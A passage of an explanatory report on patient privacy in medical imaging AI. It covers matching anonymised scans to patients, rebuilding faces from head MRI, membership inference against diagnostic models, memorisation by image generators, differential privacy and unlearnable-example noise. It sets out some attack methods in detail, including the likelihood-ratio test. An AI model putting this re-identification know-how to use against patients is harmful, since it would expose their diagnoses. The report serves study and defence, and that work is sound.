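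Software that checks outgoing files can recognise a spreadsheet full of record numbers fairly easily, so it might have stopped the Bayview upload. But it can't search the text in a scan saved as a picture unless it can also read words in images.

Weill Cornell, Bayview and Loma Linda all included staff training in their responses, but none has published evidence that it works. Involving more clinicians in writing the rules would probably help. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 30% of administrators but only 9% of care providers took an active part in AI policy. Researchers also need specific instructions, because two of the 2026 incidents arose in research. An ethics board could ask every applicant which AI service will receive the files, through what kind of account, and whether the provider may train on the files.

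## Tracing a nameless scan back to its patient

Several research teams have tried to match nameless scans to other images of the same people and have often succeeded, although hospitals that share scans usually assume that nobody can identify the patients once the names are removed. Every method needs something to compare the scan with, and the risk depends more on what an attacker already holds than on how accurate the software is.

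### Recognising people by their ribs

Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its publisher had replaced the names with numbers and put black boxes over personal details in the images.

The researchers trained a Siamese network, which uses two copies of one image-reading model. Each copy reduces one X-ray to 128 numbers. The network compares the two sets of numbers and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the X-rays are to show the same person. They trained it on about 400,000 pairs of X-rays from the same patient and as many pairs from different patients.

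The test used 100,000 image pairs from patients the network had never seen. In half of the pairs, both images came from the same person. The network recognised 46,434 of these 50,000 pairs (92.9%) and wrongly matched 889 of the other 50,000 (1.8%). Its AUC was 0.994, which means it scored a random same-person pair higher than a random different-person pair 99.4% of the time.

A slightly different version of the network recognised 97% of same-patient pairs of X-rays taken less than a year apart, and still recognised 86% when the gap was twelve years. New diseases in the later X-ray made almost no difference, probably because the network relied mainly on the shape of the lungs and ribs.

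In a second experiment, a similar network searched 25,596 X-rays for the closest match to each one, and the match came from the same patient in 99.6% of cases. The figure fell to 94.4% on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, and to 88.2% on a mixed collection of COVID-19 X-rays. Packhäuser and colleagues suspect that traces of how a hospital processes its images made matching easier in the first set, so the lower figures are a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

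Radiologists are much worse at this. In *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk*, Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026) gave 33 readers ten chest X-rays each, labelled with invented names. At least a day later, the readers saw new X-rays of six of the same patients, mixed with X-rays of six strangers. They recognised half of the returning patients but also wrongly recognised a fifth of the strangers. In 396 readings, they correctly recalled a patient's invented name or place in the sequence only five times. For an ethics board, a colleague recognising a patient's chest X-ray is probably the smaller risk.

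### CT scans, eyes, tissue and skin

Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards All-in-One Medical Image Re-Identification*, built one model that matches several kinds of image. It ranked the right patient first for 95.0% of lung CT scans, 77% to 88% of abdominal CT scans, 85.0% of brain MRI scans and 68.8% of tissue images. Some of these test sets were very small (the brain set had 55 scans of 20 people), so the figures are rough. Ganz, Ammeling and colleagues (2025), in *Re-identification from histopathology images*, found that fairly simple software could recognise patients from tissue slides.

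Tian's team also used chest X-rays to find CT scans of the same people in a private set of 1,814 patients with lung disease. The model found the right CT scan 87.3% of the time, and 94.4% after extra training on pairs of X-rays and CT scans. An attacker looking for someone's CT scan may therefore need only an old X-ray of that person.

Photographs of the retina are even more distinctive because of the pattern of blood vessels. In *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval*, Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026) searched three research collections, each covering about 4,300 to 8,500 eyes. The correct eye ranked first in 97.2% to 99.7% of searches. Nebbia and colleagues had reported lower scores in 2025, and critics attributed those scores to near-identical photographs in the test set. When Vargas Quiros and colleagues removed such photographs,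 their own scores fell by less than one percentage point. Poor photographs are harder to match. Among the worse half of the UK Biobank photographs, the correct eye ranked first in 93.5% of searches.

Cropping helps only a little. When Azizi, Scherer and colleagues (2026) cropped retinal photographs to the optic disc, the small area where the nerve leaves the eye, the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.969 (*Optic Disc Fundus Images Retain Biometric Identity Signals Under Deep Learning*).

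There is less evidence on skin and teeth, neither of which Tian's team tested. *Data After Death*, an article on the records of burn patients, warns that burn photographs may identify people by their ears or part of the outline of the face, even when the full face is not shown. Forensic dentists have long identified bodies by comparing teeth with dental X-rays taken before death, so software can probably do the same.

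### Faces in head scans

The methods for matching chest and eye images to a patient need another medical image of the same patient. But head scans include the skin, so software can rebuild the patient's face from them and compare it with ordinary photographs.

Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, recruited 84 volunteers aged 34 to 89 who had recently had a head MRI at the Mayo Clinic. They photographed each volunteer from five angles, rebuilt a three-dimensional face from each scan, and turned it into ten photograph-like pictures. Microsoft's commercial face-recognition software then compared the real photographs with the rebuilt faces. It ranked the right scan first for 70 of the 84 volunteers (83%) and in the top five for 80 (95%).

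*Facial feature removal in magnetic resonance imaging scans*, a later study of adults with Down syndrome, cites match rates of up to 98% for MRI, 78% to 83% for CT and 42% for PET. Microsoft has since restricted access to its software, so Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) tested free programs on 182 people in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants*. The best matched 58% to 59% of them, so the restriction makes an attack harder but does not prevent it.

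All of these experiments compared photographs with a small set of scans that was certain to include the right person. A presentation in the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* describes this as notably easier than identifying an unknown person's scan from among everyone in the world. The easier task is still realistic. Someone who knows that a colleague took part in a dementia study could compare the colleague's holiday photographs with the study's scans, then read the diagnosis and memory scores stored with the matching scan.

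### Removing the face

The obvious defence is to delete or replace the face before sharing the scan. In 2019, few researchers did so, because the software used to alter faces could make brain measurements less accurate.

Software for removing faces from scans has improved. ADNI, a large American study of Alzheimer's disease that shares its scans, tested four programs on 183 scans of 61 people. *Implementation and Validation of Face De‐Identification (de‐facing) in ADNI‐4* recommends removing faces because the effects on brain measurements were small. ADNI chose mri_reface, which replaces the patient's face with an average one, mainly because it left the brain intact in every scan. *A generalisable head MRI defacing pipeline* (2025) reports that another program left the brain almost unchanged in 2,566 scans of people with meningioma, a type of tumour. The brain outlines before and after face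 removal had an overlap score of 0.9975, where 1 means identical.

Face removal protects privacy less than one might expect. *Restricted access data in the neurosciences* reports a match rate of about 30% after face removal in one experiment. The protection also depends heavily on the face-removal program. *Assessment of Defacing Techniques on Medical Images for Radiation Therapy* compared scans before and after face removal. On brain MRI, one program left so much of the face that software could still pair the scans with an AUC of 0.94, while another reduced the AUC to 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. *Balancing privacy and performance* notes doubts about whether face removal can withstand newer AI models that reconstruct missing parts of an image.

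*Modified MRI Anonymization (De-Facing) for Improved MEG Coregistration* points out that the folds of the brain are also probably distinctive enough to match two scans of one person, though an attacker would need a second scan, as with chest X-rays. De-facing software also creates a problem for developers of tools for head and neck cancer, because it may delete the part of the body they want to study.

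Tian's team tried something similar with chest X-rays, training a program to change them so that they no longer resembled the patient's other X-rays but still showed the disease. The best model for matching X-rays to patients then found the right patient in 21.2% of cases, down from 91.5%, while the accuracy of software that detects disease fell only from 81.2% to 80.7%. This is promising, but the matching models had learned from unaltered X-rays, and an attacker who trained one on altered X-rays might do better.

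### Searching an archive of 100,000 patients

A method that is accurate on pairs of images may still fail when searching a large archive. Anna Berg, the invented patient from earlier, had a chest X-ray on 3 February 2025. Suppose an attacker has a different X-ray with her name on it and wants to find her in a nameless archive of 100,000 X-rays, each from a different patient.

If the attacker's software performs as well as Packhäuser's, it has about a 93% chance of recognising Berg's X-ray. It will also wrongly match 1.78% of the other 99,999 patients, or about 1,780 people. Any one X-ray on the list of matches therefore has roughly a 1 in 1,900 chance of being Berg's.

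A second clue makes the list much shorter. The table assumes a five-year archive with the same number of scans every day and patients spread evenly over 60 years of age and two sexes.

| What else the attacker knows | Patients left to search | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 1,778 |
| Month of the scan | 1,667 | 30 |
| Age and sex | 833 | 15 |
| Exact date of the scan | 55 | 1 |
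| Month, age and sex | 14 | 0.25 |

If the attacker knows the exact date, the candidates are Berg and, on average, one other person. The real numbers would be somewhat higher when the clue is age and sex, because people of the same age and sex have more similar chests.

This is a good reason to shift or remove dates, as the makers of MIMIC-CXR and I-MED did. Text in the picture also matters, even when it does not include a name, because a date stamp that the cleaning software has missed can undo a shift of the dates in the header. Some X-rays in the COVID-19 collection that Packhäuser's team used still have visible dates. In 2017 Google cancelled the release of 100,000 chest X-rays two days before publication, after the US National Institutes of Health warned that they still contained personal information.

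The table understates the risk to patients because it treats every match as equal. An attacker would sort the matches by score and start at the top, where the right patient usually was in the experiments. Better software also produces fewer false matches. At a setting that rejects only 5 in 1,000 true matches, the error rates that Vargas Quiros and colleagues measured would give about 40 false matches per 100,000 eyes on their best dataset and about 930 on their worst.

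The experiments also make the attacker look more capable than a real one would be, because nearly all of them ensured that the right person was in the archive. A real attacker often does not know whether the patient is there, and the software will return a closest match even if Berg is not. Without a second clue, the attacker may be unable to tell a correct match from a false one.

### How likely an attack is

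The attacker in this example already had a named X-ray of Berg. Packhäuser and colleagues suggest that someone could get one from a stolen CD, an accidental release by a clinic or a break-in at a hospital or insurer. Without a named image, an attacker can still link the same unknown person across several datasets and build a fuller record, but does not learn the name. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025) call this "pseudo-reidentification" in *Navigating open data sharing and privacy*. They consider it very unlikely that outsiders will identify patients in de-identified research data.

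Vargas Quiros and colleagues also think a re-identification attack on eye photographs is highly unlikely, because collections of named retinal images are hard to get. Rui Santos and colleagues argue in a commentary, summarised in AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*, that linking images to people takes deliberate intent and a lot of additional data. There seems to be no documented case of anyone using image matching to expose patients on a large scale. The known successes are experiments on volunteers or research datasets.

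This is reassuring for most chest X-rays. Few people would steal one scan in order to find another, and a thief who has broken into a hospital's archive can read the diagnoses there without matching scans. It is less reassuring for head scans that include the face, since anyone can find photographs on social media, and for patients who have posted their own scans online. It is also less reassuring about companies that already hold many named scans, such as insurers or hospital software suppliers.

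An attack might also go unnoticed, because the matching happens on the attacker's own computer and a person who is turned down for a job or an insurance policy may never learn why. Such an attack is no longer expensive. Tian's team trained its model in about two days on four gaming graphics cards, and published the code and the model. Vargas Quiros and colleagues, however, will give theirs only to verified users who sign a licence.

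The best argument for caution is that a hospital cannot take back an image once it is shared. Copies will still exist when matching software is much better, and patients cannot change their anatomy as they would a stolen password. Software from 2008 matched 27.5% of faces rebuilt from CT scans to the right photographs, and newer programs match around 80%. Hospitals therefore have to judge the risk over decades, although the legal test of whether someone is "reasonably identifiable" depends on what is practical now.

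It is unclear under US law whether head scans and retinal images count as identifiers. HIPAA's list of identifiers includes "full-face photographic images, and any comparable images", and specialists still debate whether a head scan is comparable. The list also includes biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voice prints, but does not mention retinas. If regulators decided that either kind of image was on the list, hospitals could no longer de-identify it just by deleting names and dates.

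Matching software can also help hospitals. Vargas Quiros and colleagues built theirs mainly to find photographs filed under the wrong patient, and it helped them find 363 in the part they checked of the Rotterdam Study, a long-running Dutch health study. Packhäuser and colleagues suggest using theirs to check whether the same patient appears in two datasets. A hospital could use such a tool to search public collections for scans that it never agreed to release. The hospital would be much better placed to do this than any attacker because it holds the named originals.

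## What a trained model reveals about its patients

The matching attacks need a copy of the archive to search. But a hospital that never releases its scans can still expose patients if it lets outsiders use a model trained on those scans, because the model responds slightly differently to its training images than to new ones.

### Testing whether a scan was in the training set

A diagnostic model usually returns a probability, such as a 78% chance of pneumonia. Training aims to raise the probability the model gives to the correct answer on each training image, so that probability tends to be higher for those images than for new ones. Membership inference uses this difference to estimate whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker needs a copy of the record and permission to submit it to the model, but not access to the model's internals.

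The crudest membership inference attack counts a record as part of the training data whenever the model gives the right answer with high confidence. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, using a model that sorts small photographs of animals and vehicles. The attack was right 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of photographs that looked most like training data. This is because some images are easy to classify. Any competent model will recognise a textbook pneumonia, whether or not it trained on that scan.

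Their likelihood-ratio test corrects for this. The attacker trains many models on similar data, some with the target record and some without it, and notes the probability *p* that each gives to the correct answer. The attacker converts each *p* to φ = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because these values roughly follow a bell curve, and fits one curve to the models trained with the record and another to those trained without it. The last step is to submit the record to the hospital's model and see which curve its value, φ*, fits better:

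$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\varphi^{*};\ \mu_{in},\ \sigma_{in}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\varphi^{*};\ \mu_{out},\ \sigma_{out}^2)}$$

Here 𝒩 is the height at φ* of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the record was in the training set.

Suppose models trained with Anna Berg's X-ray typically give the correct diagnosis a probability of 88%, and models trained without it 73%. The corresponding φ values are 2 and 1, and we assume a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. If the hospital's model gives 90%, that result is about 16 times as likely if her X-ray was in the training data as if it was not. An attacker who had put the chance that Berg was in the dataset at 1 in 100 should now put it at about 1 in 7.

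The original test needed more than 100 comparison models, but a newer version needs only one or two. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) used the newer test on two freely available chest X-ray models, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. They used a third public model for comparison, so they didn't train any models. The test reached an AUC of 0.61 on one model and 0.65 on the other, where 0.5 is chance. Some of this success may reflect differences between the two hospitals' images, because all the images used in training came from one hospital and all the images not used in training came from the other.

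### When membership gives away the diagnosis

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) explains the main harm. If developers trained a model only on people with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training set also learns that the patient has the disease. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests how well immunotherapy will work against cancer. An insurer with an applicant's blood results could use such a model to find out about the applicant's cancer. Knolle says in the Physics World article *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that the risk grows as the group of training patients becomes more specific.

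Some researchers think the danger is often overstated. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) tested a model trained on health records and found no significant difference between members and non-members of the training data. It argues that detecting membership is not a privacy risk in itself, especially if the training data were de-identified. This is fairly convincing for a broad collection such as MIMIC-CXR, because someone who already has Berg's chest X-ray learns little more than which hospital she attended, but much less so for scans from an HIV clinic or a dementia trial.

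The argument also assumes that the attacker has the whole record. Knolle and colleagues tested this with emergency-department records by blanking out all but 20 items, such as age, sex, the main complaint and vital signs. The attack became weaker but still worked well on some patients. They did not run this test on images, so it is unclear whether an attacker could succeed with a different X-ray of the same person.

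### Low average risk, high risk for a few

The main part of Knolle and colleagues' study covered seven datasets: chest X-rays from two American hospitals, mammograms, skin photographs, retinal images, electrocardiograms and the emergency records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, every one on a random half of the patients. They could then compare, for any single record, the models that had trained on it with those that had not. The comparison gives each record its own AUC, which is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that was not:

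$$AUC = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{in}-\mu_{out}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{in}^2+\sigma_{out}^2}}\right)$$

Φ converts the result to a probability. Berg's X-ray would score 0.92. A patient's score was the highest among their records, because one exposed record is enough to show that the patient was in the dataset.

Across all records, the attack did little better than guessing. But every dataset contained a small group of highly vulnerable patients, and for some of them the attack was almost always right. Carlini and colleagues show how an attack's overall accuracy can make it look harmless. If it is always right about one person in 1,000 and guesses about everybody else, it is right 50.05% of the time overall.

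Larger models exposed more patients. On the skin photographs, no patient scored 0.95 or more with the smallest model. The proportion rose to 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 with three progressively larger models. The largest model was also much better at diagnosis, so developers would have good reason to choose it. Larger models also exposed more patients in the Stanford chest X-rays, but the attack was generally less successful there.

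The most exposed patients were often unusual. Knolle and colleagues examined the most vulnerable 1% of records in each dataset. Mammograms that suggested cancer were almost 13 times as common among these records as in the whole dataset, although the models had learned only to judge breast density. In the emergency records, patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared more than twice as often as expected, and Black patients 31% more often. Small groups tended to be over-represented, so group size probably explains part of the pattern.

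These results are close to a worst case, because the researchers trained their comparison models on the real datasets, which an outsider would not have. Taking each patient's highest score also inflates the figures a little. The mammography patients had about 19 images each, and by a rough calculation chance alone could raise the score of a patient who was not at risk from 0.50 to about 0.57, but it could not produce a score of 0.95.

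Before releasing a model, a hospital can compare its error on new data with its error on the training data, which takes less computing than running the attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the attack's success closely follows the ratio of the first error to the second. A high ratio is a useful warning, but because the ratio is based on averages, a low one could hide a few exposed patients. Hospitals can also use membership inference as evidence that a company trained on their scans.

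### Image generators that copy their training scans

Unlike diagnostic models, which return only a few numbers, generative models produce whole images. In a 2026 article, the radiology society RSNA asks how similar a synthetic scan can be to a real one before it compromises the patient's privacy.

Most of the research concerns diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to each image in small steps until only noise is left, and the model learns to undo each step. The finished model starts from pure noise and gradually removes it until an image appears. If it has trained too long on too few scans, it may reproduce one of them.

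In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024), Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues trained seven image generators on four kinds of scan: small blocks of CT around plaques in the heart's arteries, knee MRI, brain MRI and chest X-rays. They had each generator produce as many images as it had trained on, then looked for copies of the training images.

To find copies, the team trained another network to reduce each image to a short list of numbers that stays almost the same if someone rotates, flips or slightly brightens the image. Comparing pixels works poorly because rotating a copy by a few degrees changes almost all of them. To set a threshold for similarity, the team found each training scan's closest match among real scans outside the training set, and chose the level that only 5% of training scans had a match above. A synthetic image counted as a copy if its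 similarity to a training scan was above this threshold.

On average, the generators reproduced 37.2% of their training images, and 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies. Copying was worst for the heart CT blocks, where up to 91.7% of the synthetic images were copies. For chest X-rays, the generator reproduced 32.6% of the training images, and 54.5% of its synthetic images were copies.

The detector wrongly flagged 5.9% of X-rays that the generator had never trained on. Two radiologists also examined 50 of the supposed copies, and each rejected six. One counted only 6 exact copies and the other 13, ignoring changes such as rotation or contrast. The remaining copies lacked details such as small vessels or foreign objects. Losing these details may not protect the patient, since the software that Packhäuser and colleagues built seems to recognise people by the shape of their lungs and ribs.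 *CheXGenBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for synthetic chest X-rays, uses the same kind of network to check whether a synthetic image looks like a real patient.

Generators do not always copy their training images. *CRAFT* (2026) describes generators that developers adapted from existing models by further training on medical images. None of their output came close to a training image on SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity, and a looser test flagged 2 of 200 chest X-rays. But Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* that SSIM assumes the two images line up exactly, so it can miss a shifted copy. They built a faster tool that tolerates such shifts, though they tested it only on two-dimensional brain MRI. *CRAFT* also reports that the synthetic images were no closer to the training scans than to scans not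 used in training, which is better evidence that the models had not copied.

### How dataset size and duplicates change the risk

Dar and colleagues repeated the experiment with datasets of different sizes, training on each image the same number of times.

| Training images | Share reproduced | Number reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 chest X-rays | 54% | 2,700 |
| 10,000 chest X-rays | 33% | 3,300 |
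| 20,000 chest X-rays | 18% | 3,500 |
| 1,000 brain MRI | 14% | 143 |
| 2,000 brain MRI | 13% | 255 |
| 5,000 brain MRI | 7% | 368 |

A larger dataset clearly lowers the risk to each patient. The rise in the total number may not be real, because the detector's false alarms increase with the number of synthetic images and reached 9.5% with 20,000 of them. Training for fewer rounds also helps. When the team kept total training fixed, so that the generator trained on each image less often, the share for 20,000 X-rays fell to 5.7%.

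Flipping and slightly rotating the images during training cut the share of reproduced X-rays from 32.6% to 5.6%, about the level of the false alarms. It made much less difference to the heart CT blocks, where one generator's share fell from 40.5% to 36.0%. It can also make the images worse. A flipped chest X-ray, for instance, shows the heart on the wrong side.

Images repeated in the training data are a separate problem. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports an attack on Stable Diffusion, the image generator trained on part of LAION-5B. The researchers targeted the pictures that occurred most often in the training data, generated 175 million images and found 109 near-copies, mostly of pictures that occurred at least 100 times. They also tried the 10,000 most unusual pictures and recovered none. Stable Diffusion is therefore unlikely to reproduce Lapine's clinical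 photographs, even if it was trained on them. But being rare does not guarantee safety, because Imagen, a larger Google model, reproduced 3 of 500 unusual pictures that had occurred only once.

The loose copying of medical images on Kaggle and Hugging Face makes this worse. A developer who downloads several versions of the same skin-lesion archive may train on one patient's photograph many times without noticing. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) found that a model tends to memorise duplicated images while learning normally from the others, so a model that works well overall may still reproduce that patient's photograph.

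The obvious remedy is to remove duplicate images before training. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) reports that this cut suspected copies in a general image generator's output fivefold. *MemControl* (2024) describes this as impossible for medical images because scans of different people look so alike. That seems too pessimistic, at least for identical files, which any developer can find, and for chest X-rays, where matching networks distinguish patients well. Removing duplicates is harder with MRI, where one scan consists of many similar slices. *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023) found more memorisation in brain MRI than in chest X-rays and suggests these slices as one reason.

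De-identification can contribute to memorisation. Some models generate chest X-rays from radiologists' text, and many of them train on MIMIC-CXR, whose makers replaced names and dates in the reports with underscores. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) found that reports containing these underscores were the most strongly linked to memorised images, and that existing ways of reducing memorisation when the model is in use did not solve the problem. Hospitals could replace identifying words with ordinary invented ones, although an invented date might mislead a researcher.

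### Limiting what a model learns from one patient

Differential privacy is the main countermeasure, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Consider two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one of them includes Berg's X-ray. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for any set *S* of models it might produce,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

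and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how much Berg's X-ray may change the odds. At ε = 0 it changes nothing, and the model learns nothing from anyone. At ε = 1 any outcome can be at most about 2.7 times as likely with her X-ray as without it, and at ε = 8 about 3,000 times. The parameter δ is a small allowance for exceptions, which Knolle and colleagues set to one divided by the number of records. At ε = 1, the ratio of 16 in Berg's example would almost never occur. At ε = 8, the formula does not rule it out.

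To achieve this, developers change the way the model learns:

1. They take a small random batch of images and calculate, separately for each image, how it would adjust the model's numbers.
2. They clip these adjustments. If one is larger than a fixed limit, *C*, they shrink it to *C*, so that no image can have an outsized effect.
3. They add up the clipped adjustments, add random noise in proportion to *C*, and use the result to update the model.
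4. They keep a running total of the ε spent and stop before it exceeds the budget they chose.

For a batch of *B* images with adjustments *g*₁ to *g*_B, the update is

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2C^2)\right)$$

where σ sets the amount of noise. More noise gives a smaller ε and, usually, a less accurate model.

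### The cost in accuracy

*Private, fair and accurate* (2023) measured how differential privacy affects diagnostic accuracy on 193,311 chest X-rays. The average AUC fell from 0.90 without differential privacy to 0.87 at ε = 7.89, which means that the model ranks a healthy patient above a sick one about 13 times in 100 instead of 10. A hospital would have to decide whether protection against an attack that few people are likely to attempt justifies the extra errors.

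A model could be less accurate for small groups of patients because it learns less about those who are rare in its training data, and differential privacy adds to this problem. Unusual scans tend to call for large adjustments to the model, which clipping shrinks, and when only a few patients share a condition, the added noise can hide what their scans have in common. The chest X-ray study nevertheless found that private training did not increase differences in accuracy by age or sex. The later published version, *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, added CT scans of the pancreas and found signs that difficult diagnoses and some subgroups lost more accuracy. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) notes that private training can preserve or reduce fairness.

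Knolle and colleagues found that patients from small groups are often the most exposed. Differential privacy would therefore help them most, but a less accurate diagnosis may also harm them most. The researchers cite theoretical arguments that a model must memorise some unusual cases to perform as well as possible, and conclude that some trade-off between privacy and accuracy is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. They are still optimistic, because recent studies have achieved strong privacy guarantees with little loss of accuracy.

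### Do weak settings protect patients?

Many developers would accept differential privacy if they could use a very large privacy budget (ε), which barely reduces accuracy. The formal guarantee then means almost nothing, but the noise may still stop real attacks. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) found that even very large budgets made it impossible to reconstruct medical training images, with a negligible drop in accuracy. This is plausible, since a reconstruction has to recover thousands of pixels and a little noise can spoil it. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) found that well-tuned differential privacy, even at a setting too weak to guarantee anything, did better than all five defences it tested that offer no formal guarantee.

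Membership inference is harder to stop, because the attacker only needs to learn whether a patient's data was used in training. Knolle and colleagues found that the attack became less successful as ε fell, but that protecting every patient took stronger privacy settings than researchers had thought necessary. At ε = 1, some patients were still more exposed than the privacy guarantee seemed to allow.

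This happened because the guarantee covered single records, while many patients had several. For a patient with 19 mammograms, a guarantee of ε = 1 per image may be as weak as ε = 19. Developers can avoid this by clipping each patient's total contribution instead of each image's, though the model then learns less from patients with many scans.

Weak privacy settings therefore look reasonable for a model trained on a broad population if the main worry is that someone will recover an image, but they are not enough if being in the dataset reveals a disease. The chest X-ray study calls the choice of ε a matter of policy, and patients have so far had little say in it.

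According to Physics World, hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy. Knolle and colleagues suggest strict access controls as an alternative or an addition. A hospital could let only its own doctors use the model, or have the model return "pneumonia likely" instead of a percentage. The second measure gives an attacker less information, but researchers have also designed attacks that use only the model's final answer. Access controls fail once someone publishes the model file. Whether such a file can count as personal data under EU law depends partly on how much patient information an attacker could extract from it.

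### What synthetic scans can and cannot do

Dar and colleagues' results show that a synthetic scan may be a real patient's scan without a name, and the publisher may not realise it. Sharing synthetic scans instead of real ones may therefore not avoid the problem, though many researchers hope it will. Copies also do little to enlarge a training set, since a dataset that is two-thirds copies adds far fewer new examples than its size suggests.

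A hospital can compare every synthetic scan with the originals and discard those that are too similar. This makes the published images safer, but it depends on how well the comparison detects copies. It also doesn't help if the hospital publishes the generator, because anyone can then make new, unfiltered images. Dar and colleagues describe a two-stage method that filters the first generator's output and trains a second generator on what remains. The second generator never trains on a real scan, though its images may be worse.

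The generator can also be trained with differential privacy, and the guarantee then covers every image it produces. But the noise this adds during training makes rare features harder to learn, and generators already learn them poorly. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *Can Diffusion Models Generalize?*, warn that generators can memorise individual patients and still fail to learn rare diseases, uncommon medical devices and under-represented ethnic groups well. A diagnostic tool trained on their output could miss the patients who most need it. In the RSNA article, Xiong also stresses that privacy measures must keep a model reliable for subtle findings and rare conditions.

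Synthetic scans do not settle the question of consent either. People who object to commercial reuse of even anonymous scans would probably also object to a company buying synthetic scans made from theirs.

Synthetic data are more useful for work that does not depend on medical accuracy, such as testing software or teaching students how to handle the files. Some of UK Biobank's leaks happened because researchers published participants' records along with their code. The researchers could have shown that the code worked by using an invented dataset with the same columns and file formats, which they could have made without a realistic generator.

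## Adding noise that makes scans useless for training

Differential privacy works only if the developer agrees to use it, and a hospital that posts scans online cannot make everyone who downloads them do so. Some researchers have therefore tried to build protection into the images by adding noise too faint to notice, designed so that a model trained on the altered scans does badly on normal ones. The altered images are called unlearnable examples.

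### How the noise misleads a model

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Unlearnable Examples*. Training changes a model's parameters more when the model's error on an image is larger. They therefore looked for noise that makes the error on each training image as small as possible. The model can then get the right answers from the noise without learning much from the picture.

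In symbols, they solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\lVert z_i\rVert_\infty\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+z_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad \rho=\frac{8}{255}$$

Here *x*ᵢ is one of *n* images, *y*ᵢ is its label and *z*ᵢ is the noise added to it. The model *f* has adjustable numbers θ, and the loss 𝓛 measures its error. The inner minimum picks the noise for each image, and the outer one trains the model. The limit ρ allows each pixel to change by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the scale.

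The software alternates between training the model for a few steps and adjusting the noise on every image to lower the error further. It stops when the model makes almost no mistakes on the altered images. The owner then discards the model and publishes the altered images.

### A worked example

Suppose each scan has two pixels. Pixel A lies where a lung nodule (a small lump) would show, and tends to be brighter if there is one. Pixel B has nothing to do with the disease. A half-trained model gives each scan the score

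$$s = 0.05\,(A-115) + 0.05\,(B-100)$$

and turns it into a probability of a nodule, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The training set has four scans, and B happens to be 100 in all of them.

| Scan | A | Nodule probability at first | B after noise | Probability with noise | Probability after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule 1 | 140 | 78% | 108 | 84% | 99% |
| Nodule 2 | 110 | 44% | 108 | 54% | 98% |
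| Healthy 1 | 100 | 32% | 92 | 24% | 1% |
| Healthy 2 | 120 | 56% | 92 | 46% | 2% |

At first the model gets the second and fourth scans wrong, because A is an unreliable sign. A higher B raises the score slightly, so noise that adds 8 to B in the nodule scans and subtracts 8 in the healthy ones lowers the average loss from 0.57 to 0.42. Real noise would alter A as well.

As training continues on the altered scans, the model relies more and more on B because B separates the two groups perfectly. The last column is for an assumed weight on B of 0.5, up from 0.05. The loss there is 0.015, so the model has almost no error left to correct.

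A new patient arrives with a clear nodule (A = 140). This scan has no added noise, and B is 93, an ordinary variation between patients. The half-trained model would have estimated a 71% chance of a nodule, but the fully trained one estimates 10% because the meaningless difference in B outweighs the nodule.

### What the first experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested the noise on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, where random guessing scores 10%. A network called ResNet-18 scored 94.8% after training on the original photographs and 19.9% after training on the altered ones. The researchers made the noise with ResNet-18, but it also worked on three other networks, which scored between 18.9% and 29.0%. On larger photographs of 100 kinds of object, ResNet-18's score fell from 60.4% to 12.2%.

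They also tried adding the same pattern to every image in a class. This was usually more effective and took less work, but the pattern is easier to discover because averaging the images in a class may reveal it.

Adding noise does not stop a developer from building the product if enough other scans are available. With noise on 80% of the photographs, the model's accuracy was still 86.9%. A model trained only on the remaining 20% reached 84.3%, so the altered photographs added very little.

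The noise would be most useful to a hospital that holds nearly all the existing images of some condition. When Huang and colleagues added noise only to the bird photographs, the model recognised almost no birds but did well on the other classes.

### A version made for medical images

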